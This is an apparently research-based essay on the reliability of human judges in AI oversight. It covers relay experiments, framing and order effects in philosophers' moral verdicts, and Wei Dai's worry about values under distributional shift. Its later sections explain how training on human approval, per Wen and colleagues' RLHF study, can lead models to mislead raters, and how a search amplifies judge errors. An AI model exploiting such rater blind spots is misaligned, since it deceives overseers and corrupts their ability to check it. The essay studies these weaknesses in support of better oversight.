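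The experimenters had also chosen tasks that divide naturally and worked out in advance how to divide each one. They point out that many complex tasks have no obvious divisions. Even simple tasks may have a size below which splitting stops helping. Sorting only three lines, for example, might be no easier in pieces, because a person can hold all three in mind.

### Plans that have to change

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) examined the chat logs, survey answers and finished work of 22 workers in six online teams, each of which had a web development project and a fixed workflow to follow. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when they saw a need to. For example, after the designer's stage has ended, a programmer might discover that the page design won't work with the data.

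Retelny and colleagues concluded, in line with research on organizations, that any sufficiently complex goal requires changes that nobody can specify in advance. If that is right, adding stages to a fixed workflow can't solve the problem, because its designers would have to anticipate every discovery that people make while carrying it out. Their evidence comes from six case studies, which show how workflows hinder complex work but don't measure how much quality is lost. Their explanation is consistent with other projects in which online specialists completed product designs, software and games in organizations that could change their structure as the work went on.

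Amplification is less rigid than these workflows, because the person who asks the subquestions can change direction after each answer. If a subquestion rests on a mistake, the people answering it can only say so in their answer, and they may know too little about the project to notice.

Familiarity also helps people work together. In a field experiment by Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016), crowd teams whose members already knew one another performed twice as well as teams of strangers. Factored cognition is designed to work without this advantage.

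### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay experiment to test how far strangers could get by continuing one another's unfinished work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. A simple one asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem and had ten minutes to write code and make notes in a shared document. Each later player had ten minutes to continue from the notes and code left by earlier players. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

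Ten minutes may be barely enough to read the description of a difficult problem. Most players would therefore not have time to both understand the whole problem and contribute. They would have to rely on earlier players to set them a smaller task that they could do without understanding the rest. The experiment was meant to test whether people could work this way.

Altogether, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and the total working time was 48 hours.

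Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a problem. The relay's 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many problems received about as much time as one person would have needed. Including failed attempts, the relay took 12 hours of work per problem solved.

Those figures exaggerate how much less efficient the relay was than working alone. Players were spread unevenly over the problems, many chains were short, and no group of solo players worked on the same problems under controlled conditions. The participants were also new to relay work and might have improved with practice. Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone, and could not tell how much of the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

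The results on individual problems are more informative than the totals. Players quickly built on one another's work to solve the problem Prize Strings. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure. Seven people made good progress on a third problem without finishing it.

The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work if everyone used the full ten minutes. They made substantial progress on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9, but they never fixed an error in one line of the program. The program kept a record of which digits a number had used so far, and the faulty line failed to record the first digit. To find the error, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly long program within ten minutes.

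The forty-one players were not independent reviewers of the line of code, because each started from the same program and had the same short time to read it. When everyone is short of time, an ordinary slip can become a systematic error. One person with an uninterrupted hour would have had a better chance of finding the mistake.

Notes caused as much trouble as code. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, this player spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the notes. Progress was easiest when somebody had left a definite task. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

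The players developed some remedies as they went. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out text to show what the next person could skip. Some spent their turns tidying the notes and writing down next steps, which left them no time to work on the problem. The players of at least one problem wrote this down as a strategy. Ought did not test whether assigning certain players to organize the notes would help players solve more problems.

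The organizer recommended that the software let players choose what the next person sees first, and that a player who creates a subtask start by stating exactly what result it has to return. Both changes would save time, but they would also give each player more influence over what later players overlook. If a player hides the details of a piece of code behind a note that it works, a bug in that code becomes harder to find.

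Unlike context-limited judges, relay players could see everything that earlier players had written, but they didn't have time to read it. In 2019 Ought switched to software that split a task into a tree of separate questions and showed each person only one of them. This meant that nobody had to read a ten-page document, but also that nobody could notice an error in another part of the work.

### What survives a chain of people

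Psychologists have studied chains like these using versions of the children's game of telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) followed information about triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient whose safety was controversial, through 15 chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about triclosan and discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

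As participants passed information about a danger from person to person, it became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different stories. People's impressions of the danger survived better than the facts did. Participants adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, which influenced how the next person judged the risk. The same thing could happen to notes in an oversight scheme. If a note keeps its writer's verdict but loses the reasons for it, the next person has no basis for checking the verdict before following it.

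A worrying verdict may also be harder to pass on than a reassuring one. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, members of a network faced a simulated disaster that might or might not strike, and could signal to their neighbors beforehand that they were safe or in danger. True and false signals spread at about the same speed, but safe signals spread faster than danger signals, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings.

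People can learn to correct this. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played several rounds of a game. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings reached more people in later rounds. Repeating the game gives people some experience of which signals to trust, but judges of AI research may wait years to learn whether a reassuring verdict was wrong, if they learn it at all.

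Work sometimes improves as it passes along a chain of people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, an overview of research on cultural evolution, describes experiments in which people took turns modifying objects such as paper airplanes and baskets. The objects were more likely to improve when participants could teach or talk to one another. They could also improve when nobody understood why a design worked, as long as people copied the successful designs and dropped the others.

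The best-known demonstration of this is *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the center and on how they are balanced, because an unbalanced wheel can get a faster start. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster over chains of five people, but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve.

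In a second version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This didn't make the wheels faster. Many of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory tended to experiment with that factor and neglect the other, so they came to understand the first better and the second worse.

Other researchers dispute how general this result is. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that a later study using the same experimental framework found instead that understanding the technology helped people improve it. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the participants had learned basic physics at school, so their behavior may reveal little about how people without formal education developed tools. This objection matters less for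 AI oversight because the judges will usually have had formal education too.

Explanations become more valuable when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc, a root that people prepare by traditional steps whose purpose they often don't know. Copying the steps works while everything stays the same, but someone who has to use different materials needs to know what each step is for. Oversight is more like working with different materials, since each new AI system may behave differently from the last.

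Participants in the wheel experiment also saw the wheel's speed after every attempt, so they could keep a good arrangement without knowing why it was good. Relays and oversight schemes usually lack this kind of feedback. The relay players could check the final answer but had no comparable score for a half-finished program. On a fuzzy research question, even the final answer may be impossible to check. People working in a chain on such a question depend much more on the explanations they pass along, and the wheel experiment suggests that a partial explanation can mislead the next person.

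Leaving a clear next step lets a stranger contribute within ten minutes, but it also directs their attention to one part of the problem. Forty-one people could each have followed sensible instructions for the next piece of the program without looking at the incorrect line.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to train an AI system on human judgments of this kind. They used GPT-3, a language model that could take in only a small part of a book at a time. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries for individual pieces and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers trained the model on both. A person judging a higher-level summary could read the summaries it was based on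 instead of the book.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book in full and rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and about 15% received a 5. Most were clearly worse than human ones. They often read like lists of events with little to connect them.

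Splitting up the book may have contributed to this. A small detail in the second chapter can explain the ending, but the model that summarized that chapter did not have the ending, and a person comparing two summaries of the chapter might well have preferred the one without the detail. Nobody working from the summaries could then restore it. The researchers gave the model summaries of earlier text as context, but these could not show which details would matter later.

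The project's method of summarizing books is now mostly of historical interest because current models can read a whole novel at once. But the project still shows that people can provide a usable training signal for a long task while seeing only parts of it. The researchers could tell how good the summaries were because other people read the whole books. That check is impossible when a task is too large for any one person.

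### Delegation and responsibility

People who hand over part of a task may also feel less responsible for how it turns out. Economists have tested this with games in which one person decides how much money to give another. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could choose someone else to make this decision for them. They tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, which let them get a selfish outcome without making the selfish choice themselves. The recipients received less as a result.

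People can also distance themselves from dishonesty by delegating to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who could earn more money by misreporting die rolls. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it, using explicit rules, examples for it to learn from, or a general goal ranging from accuracy to profit. Participants requested more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. For example, a person who set the goal to maximum profit could get false reports without writing any.

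Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine agents that received instructions in ordinary language. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But the machines were much more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, so delegating to them removed a check that a reluctant person would have provided.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In the study that recounts Hamman and colleagues' experiment, participants played a different game, in which a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. They behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents. One possible reason is that people have to instruct an agent in advance, which commits them to a plan before the others have acted.

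*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* also found less harm than its researchers expected. When some participants could secretly let a language model decide for them, they did so about 41% of the time, but payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. In another comparison, people were about equally prosocial toward the model whether their partner had chosen to delegate to it or it had been assigned the decision at random.

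These experiments measure what people did with money, and feeling less responsible is only one possible explanation for their behavior. They also differ from most oversight work, because a judge who is paid the same for every verdict gains nothing by cheating. Carelessness may be the greater danger. If she knows thirty other people are judging parts of the same argument, she may assume somebody else will catch what she misses. Soylent's workers often did the minimum, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test whether the workers would have tried harder if no later stage corrected their mistakes.

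The findings on vague instructions apply more directly to the person who writes the subquestions. Suppose a developer's employee has to organize the safety assessment of a new model while under pressure to release it. She would probably refuse to ask anyone for a false report, but she might be less troubled about asking thirty people, or thirty copies of an AI system, to find evidence that the model is safe.

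## Judging far-fetched hypothetical cases

The relay players worked under unusual conditions, but a website could check their answers. There is no such check when an AI system proposes an action, rule or outcome that nobody has experienced and a person has to judge whether it is acceptable. Voudouris and colleagues point out that developers rely on human judgment at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. A bad judgment about such a case can therefore do damage at several stages.

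Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, imagines that you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May you shut the game down? Does it help to save its state first, and does it still help if you never intend to resume? What if you can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures later from a stored number? What if two identical copies are running side by side and you want to close one? Most people will have some reaction to each version, but nobody has ever acted on such a reaction and seen the result. An AI system that manages a data center might one day need an answer. Always refusing to shut the game down could also be a mistake, because if shutting it down is harmless, the computer could be doing something more valuable.

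### The argument for distrust

Philosophers test moral principles on imaginary cases, and they disagree about how strange the cases may be. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, use that term for short, wholly invented scenarios that range from the unlikely to the wildly imaginative. Jakob Elster took up the question in 2011 in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, and Edouard Machery argued in a 2017 book, *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, that most judgments about philosophical cases are too unreliable to count as evidence. One version of the argument for distrust goes like this:

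1. People become good at judging a kind of case by meeting many like it and finding out when they were wrong.
2. Far-fetched cases differ from familiar ones in ways that matter to the verdict.
3. A skill learned on one kind of case may fail on another, so nobody should rely on it there without checking.

The claim that good judgment is learned from feedback fits chess or medicine better than ethics. People seldom find out that a moral judgment was mistaken, even in ordinary cases. If good moral judgment required such feedback, everyday moral judgments would be unreliable too, and the strangeness of a case would have little effect on reliability.

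Only some far-fetched cases differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter. A story about a Martian who breaks a promise has an unusual setting but raises a familiar moral question. Machery is concerned with cases that separate features that usually occur together. Killing someone, for example, usually involves malice or recklessness and leaves things worse than before. In a story where a well-meaning person kills one stranger to save five, the killing occurs without those other features. A reader who has only ever reacted to all of them together may not know which one she is reacting to.

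A philosopher who doubts a verdict on an outlandish case can set the case aside, arguing that moral principles only have to work in the actual world. Someone supervising an AI system can't always do that, because the system may carry out whatever she approves. It therefore matters a lot how reliable ordinary judgment remains in unusual cases, which experimenters can partly test.

### The same cases in a different order

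Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems. In the case called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy man into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar, but most reject pushing the man.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, showed pairs of cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both acts, while those who saw Switch first often accepted Switch but still condemned Push. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% of philosophers rated the two acts the same when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. Among those with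 a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. Order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of people without philosophical training.

Some philosophers had argued that the biases found in laypeople don't threaten philosophy, because philosophers have practice with far-fetched cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, says it was clear from the start that this "expertise defense" might only delay the challenge, since experimenters could easily run the same tests on philosophers.

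In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim into the boxcar's path. To encourage reflection, the researchers made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to variants of the case. This group's median time on the first case was 98 seconds, twice that of the others.

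Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so on average participants considered the same act slightly good or slightly bad depending on the order of the cases. The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

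Neither philosophical training nor reflection detectably reduced these shifts, although the study had at least a 95% chance of detecting a small difference. About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment, but their judgments shifted as much as those of the other philosophers. Ethics specialists seemed to be affected more than other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance. Among the specialists, 26% rated the two acts the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

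Reflection did change people's answers. Of those asked to reflect, 39% rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of those who weren't asked. They evidently thought about the cases, but started from whichever one they had read first. A minute and a half is very little time for a moral problem, so these results don't show what weeks of study would do. But a rater working through a queue of AI proposals is more likely to have about that long than a week.

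### The same case in different words

The second study also included a problem about risk. A disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain. Program B has a one-quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarters chance of saving nobody. Some participants read this version, while others read about the same programs in terms of how many people would die. Of the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the text spoke of people being saved, and 79% chose it when the text spoke of people dying. In the other academics the figures were 43% and 83%. (The results combine the disease problem with a similar one about a nuclear accident.)

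These answers would be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", as David Mandel has suggested, because the two versions would then describe different prospects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this. Each participant saw one problem in each wording, and answers to the second split more evenly, although the words meant the same as before. Experts on framing effects should also have known that the numbers were exact, yet the wording swayed them as much as it did other participants.

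Other kinds of professional experience may not help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the wording of the disease problem than college students. This matters for any plan to replace crowd workers with experts, because experts' greater factual knowledge may not help with problems that already state all the facts.

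The smaller gap on the second problem suggests a simple precaution. A scheme could show each judge both wordings, or show each wording to half the judges and flag the question if the two groups' verdicts differ. The second option adds no reading time, but it only catches the wordings that somebody thought to vary.

### From cases to rules

Supervisors also have to approve general rules, and they may test a rule against examples before accepting it. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) suggests that the order of the examples can affect whether people accept the rule. Participants judged the cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing it as a side effect. This is the standard justification for treating Push and Switch differently. Among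 philosophers, 62% accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, favored the same response as the order of the first pair, the figures were 70% and 28%.

Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to fit. This part of the work is much less secure than the rest. The effect vanished in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. But the questionnaire had changed in several ways, and few participants were in conditions close to the original, so this failure to replicate doesn't settle whether the effect is real.

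The order of cases might also influence a whole field. Philosophers widely accept diverting a trolley onto a sidetrack that loops back. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka quoted his earlier conjecture that this may be because they first met the case alongside Switch. Otsuka had shown a class of undergraduates a case like Push and then a new looping case, and most of those who voted rejected killing the one person in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relation between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions. A team writing rules for an AI system could be influenced in a similar way if the first strange case it discussed became the model for later ones.

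### Disbelief and low stakes

Readers may not accept the facts of a far-fetched case. Trolley stories, for example, have implausibly few options and implausibly certain results. In *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019), Körner, Joffe and Deutsch found that less plausible dilemmas led to more deontological judgments, which follow a rule such as "do not kill" even when breaking it would save more lives.

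They considered two possible reasons. People might resist a story designed to force a particular choice, or they might weigh harms and benefits using their own estimate of what would happen. Push illustrates the second reason. Suppose a reader thinks the man's body has only a 15% chance of stopping the boxcar. Pushing him then saves 0.75 lives on average and kills one person, so even someone who cares only about the number of deaths should refuse. An experimenter who took the story at face value would record a moral objection to sacrificing one for five, when the reader's objection was practical.

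The same confusion could affect an AI system's training. Suppose the system forecasts that a drastic quarantine would stop an epidemic within a week, and a human judge rejects the plan because she doesn't believe the forecast. A developer might conclude that she puts liberty above lives. Asking judges separately how likely the forecast is to be right would help developers distinguish doubt about the forecast from a preference for liberty.

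People also know that their answer to a hypothetical question will have no consequences. In 2018, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice in a cage were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked, but the participants didn't know this. Only 16% declined to press the button, while 34% of people who merely imagined the situation said they would decline. Participants' answers to standard written dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button, but did partly predict how they experienced the decision.

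Economists have found that people usually say they would pay more for something, such as the protection of a forest, than they do when the payment is real. When Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2005, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, and in some studies it was far higher. With the mice, by contrast, people were more reluctant in the hypothetical case than in the real one, so a developer could not apply a single correction to all hypothetical answers.

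A real choice is not necessarily the correct one. Someone with 20 seconds to save five mice may act out of panic, and someone who keeps her money may be less generous than she thinks she should be. Neither the hypothetical nor the real condition meets Irving and Askell's standard of a fully informed judge with unlimited time. The experiments show that hypothetical and real choices differ, which is a problem for schemes that use one to predict the other.

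### How many verdicts change

Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that critics had overstated the damage from framing effects, because most people's moral verdicts stay the same whichever version they read. The 2015 study allows a rough check of this claim because it assigned the versions at random. A 21-point gap between two groups means that at least 21% of people would have answered differently given the other version, and the share could be higher if some people shift in the opposite direction.

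| Verdict | First version | Second version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch deserve the same rating | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) | 21 |
| Drop and Switch deserve the same rating | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) | 24 |
| Philosophers choose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") | 47 |
| Other academics choose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") | 40 |

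The trolley results are compatible with Demaree-Cotton's claim, but the disease results fit it badly, since at most 53% of philosophers would have given the same answer to both wordings. For an oversight scheme, how evenly judges are divided also matters, not just the size of the gap. Under majority vote, judges would call Push and Switch different in either order. The gap is almost the same size for Drop and Switch, but there the order alone would decide the verdict, because opinion was close to evenly divided.

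An oversight scheme could cope with order effects if there were a way to tell which verdicts were unstable. In 2010, Jennifer Wright asked students to judge whether characters in short stories knew something or merely believed it. When the order of the stories changed, verdicts on clear cases, such as someone who forms a belief by flipping a coin, stayed the same, while verdicts on some of philosophy's contested cases shifted. The students were also more confident about the clear cases, which suggests that judges' confidence could help identify which of their answers are unstable.

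Wright compared one person's confidence across several cases, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared people who said they had settled views with people who didn't. This difference may explain why confidence went with stable answers in Wright's study, while the philosophers who claimed a stable opinion shifted their answers as much as everyone else. The designers of an oversight scheme might therefore learn something from which questions a judge finds hard, but little from which judges say they are sure of themselves. Wright's cases were about knowledge, so we would need to test whether confidence is as good a guide on moral questions.

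Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, has reviewed the evidence and argues that intuitions about philosophical cases vary surprisingly little between cultures or between men and women, contrary to critics' earlier concerns. If he is right, developers have less reason to worry about whom they recruit. But order and wording affected philosophers and other academics by similar amounts, and a more varied panel won't correct a bias that its members share.

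### Whether arguments make a difference

Debate about strange cases would be pointless if people's verdicts on them were only gut reactions. In 2017, Wysocki tested whether arguments change such verdicts, using a story about a man who reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to him, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Participants in four countries said whether he really knew the time or only believed it. Short arguments for either answer had no significant effect on their verdicts.

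The argument that he did know was poor, however. It was that his belief was true and might help him catch a train. Later experimenters repeated the test with 740 people and added a better argument, that he had strong evidence because town clocks are usually reliable and he could see this one plainly. With no argument, 17% said he knew the time. With the original argument, 18% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and with the better one, 25% did.

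In a second experiment, 1,665 people read three stories of this kind, presented as conversations between two friends. On average, 54% said the character had knowledge when the second friend gave no opinion, 66% when she argued that he did, and 44% when she argued that he didn't. So people respond to reasons, and the comparison between the weak and the better argument suggests that the quality of the reasons matters. But these participants had probably never thought about the cases before, so people with settled views may be harder to persuade. They also heard only one side, and both sides had a reasonable case.

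A change in how the question was asked seems to have mattered even more. Among people who were given no argument, 17% in the first experiment said that the man really knew the time, while 45% in the second said that he knew it. The story had changed slightly, but the experimenters thought the difference came mainly from replacing the options "really knows" and "only believes" with "knows" and "does not know". A developer who balanced the arguments on each side could still have determined the result by the choice of answer options.

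### Unstable and wrong

An experimenter can measure instability by changing the order or wording of the cases. To measure error, she also needs ground truth, which she may not be able to establish for moral questions. Instability is still some evidence of error. If a person would call Switch acceptable in one order and wrong in the other, and the question has one correct answer, that person is mistaken in one of the two orders, but the experiment doesn't show which.

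Disagreement between participants also sets a minimum error rate. Averaged over the two orders, 58% of participants gave Drop and Switch the same rating and 42% did not. If there is a correct answer, at least 42% of these judgments were wrong. No such calculation can show that a judgment is right. Everyone might give the same verdict in every order and be wrong, as whole societies have been about slavery. Schwitzgebel similarly says that if warning philosophers about order effects made them more consistent, they might only settle on an answer that is no closer to the truth.

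Some unstable answers aren't errors. Both programs in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so a person could reasonably consider them equally good and pick either. If she picks according to the wording, no single choice is a mistake. But an AI system trained on thousands of such choices, all collected using the wording about people being saved, would learn that people dislike risk. It might then apply this to cases where the gamble was clearly better.

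### Values outside familiar conditions

Dai worries about how human values hold up in unfamiliar situations generally, not only about the order of questions. Machine learning systems work well on material similar to their training data but can fail badly on anything else, a problem called distributional shift. Human values also formed in a limited range of circumstances, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to be sturdier. AI could change people's circumstances very quickly, for example by giving them great power or options they have never had. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give effectively random answers. Dai used to think of human failures as occasional bugs in rare cases, but came to believe that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations and badly in the situations all around it.

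The trolley experiments give this view only limited support. Verdicts varied with the order in which participants saw the cases, but they were far from random. Only 2% of participants rated Switch as worse than the other case they saw. But trolley problems involve familiar things, such as death, rescue and physical force. People may judge less reliably when asked about the creatures in the game, where it is unclear what would count as a death.

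Other AI safety researchers have replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react. They can notice that a situation is unfamiliar and slow down, and explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that explicit reasoning may eventually lead to the right answers, given enough time and friendly discussion, but perhaps only for a few people who are especially good at it. In the meantime, people often reason toward what they already want to believe. The results on philosophers support Dai's view, at least for the short periods of reflection that the experimenters could impose.

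Another critic considers reflection more dangerous than gut feeling. A person with a grand theory of society may conclude that some class of people has to die to bring about a golden age, and her gut feeling that mass killing is wrong may be all that stops her. Dai replies that gut feelings also formed on a narrow range of cases and are of little use for questions about copied creatures in a game. He suggests that instinct and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, or when a person is so confident in one that she ignores the other. Even when the check works, people learn only that something is wrong and still have to find out what.

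There is also a philosophical objection. If a person's values are the standard for judging what is good for her, it is hard to see how they could be mistaken about an alien situation. She might just be indifferent between two outcomes she has no feeling for. Dai concedes he has no precise account, but he thinks some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. A value someone held only because a cosmic ray struck her brain would deserve less weight than one she learned in childhood or could defend with good reasons.

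He also suggests that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, so they can't apply them when the situation is too strange to picture. If he is right, part of the problem is that people don't understand the case, and experimenters can measure understanding even when there is no agreed moral answer. In the stopped-clock study, participants answered simple factual questions about the story, and the researchers excluded anyone who got them wrong. Judges in an oversight scheme could face similar questions before their verdicts count.

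Much of the disagreement is about priorities. Several researchers accepted that people behave badly in some situations but thought other problems were more urgent, or hoped that training the people who supervise AI systems would be enough. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list published in November 2025, Dai still counts distributional shift among the sources of what he calls human safety problems. He also expresses some hope there that future AI advisers could help decision-makers understand such problems.

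Dai proposes that AI systems follow the judgments people would reach in a safe, familiar and supportive setting, protected from sudden change and manipulation. But a person in such a setting would be judging a strange situation from a distance, like the people who only imagined the mice. A defender replied that the person could choose to have any experiences they thought would improve their judgment, once they felt ready. No one can run that procedure on a real person, so an AI system would have to guess its result from the judgments people actually give.

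A more modest approach is to postpone irreversible decisions until people understand them better. In Dai's game, that would mean saving the creatures' state before shutting anything down. Saving takes some storage and keeps the option of resuming, but Dai also asks whether it is acceptable to pause the creatures at all.

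## Inputs selected because people misjudge them

Training an AI system on human approval can amount to a search for the cases people are most likely to get wrong. The system produces many outputs, and training favors the kinds that people approve, including those they approve by mistake. Nobody had made such a search for the trolley experiments, in which philosophers read cases that other philosophers had invented to test moral principles.

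### How a search magnifies a small error rate

Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of answers. She will almost certainly judge a randomly picked answer correctly. But suppose a program generates 500 independent answers and looks for one that she misjudges. The chance that she judges all 500 correctly is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the search finds at least one misjudged answer 99.3% of the time. On average, she misjudges five of the 500. Her error rate on randomly picked answers is still 1%, but the program selects answers that she gets wrong.

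A more careful judge mostly makes the search longer. If she is wrong about 0.1% of answers, a search through 500 candidates finds one she misjudges 39% of the time, and searching 5,000 brings the figure back to 99.3%. A second judge helps a great deal if the errors are random. If two judges each misjudge 1% of answers independently, both are wrong about one answer in 10,000, so a search through 500 finds an answer that fools both only about 5% of the time. If the error is systematic, the second judge doesn't help because both judges make the same mistake.

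A search for answers that the judge approves also finds correct ones, if there are any. Suppose the judge approves every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If one candidate in ten is correct, about 8% of the answers she approves are wrong. If only one in a thousand is correct, that share rises to 91%. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that the AI system rarely gets right.

### Training as a search

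The vacation example followed the standard way to train on approval, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second model, which predicts people's ratings and scores the system's outputs, is called the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training acts directly only on the score. If raters tend to approve answers that sound confident, the reward model learns to score such answers highly. The system then shifts toward giving them, right or wrong, without any intention to deceive.

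Unlike a search through 500 independent candidates, training makes outputs similar to each success more likely, so a misjudged answer can quickly become common. But training optimizes against the reward model, which makes some mistakes that a person would not. When a system exploits one of those, people can see that the output is bad and reject it. People who check outputs throughout training might also notice a weakness while the system is still learning to exploit it. Checking only helps with errors that people can recognize.

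### Small changes to images

Experiments have tested whether adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool machines, also fool people. Small changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a bear for a truck, although the picture looks much the same to a person.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images altered so that classifiers would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted further viewing, and participants pressed one of two buttons. For comparison, the experimenters also used images with the same alteration added upside down, which created just as much visual clutter but hardly affected the classifiers.

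Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on these controls, as were 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial images than on the controls. The alterations also steered people toward a particular mistake. When neither button was correct, for example when the picture showed an airplane and the choices were cat and dog, participants more than half the time chose the animal that the alteration favored.

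People with unlimited viewing time were generally not fooled. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, participants misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls, and Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture. They therefore ran three further experiments with much fainter alterations and about 390 people in each. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices matched those of classifiers about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

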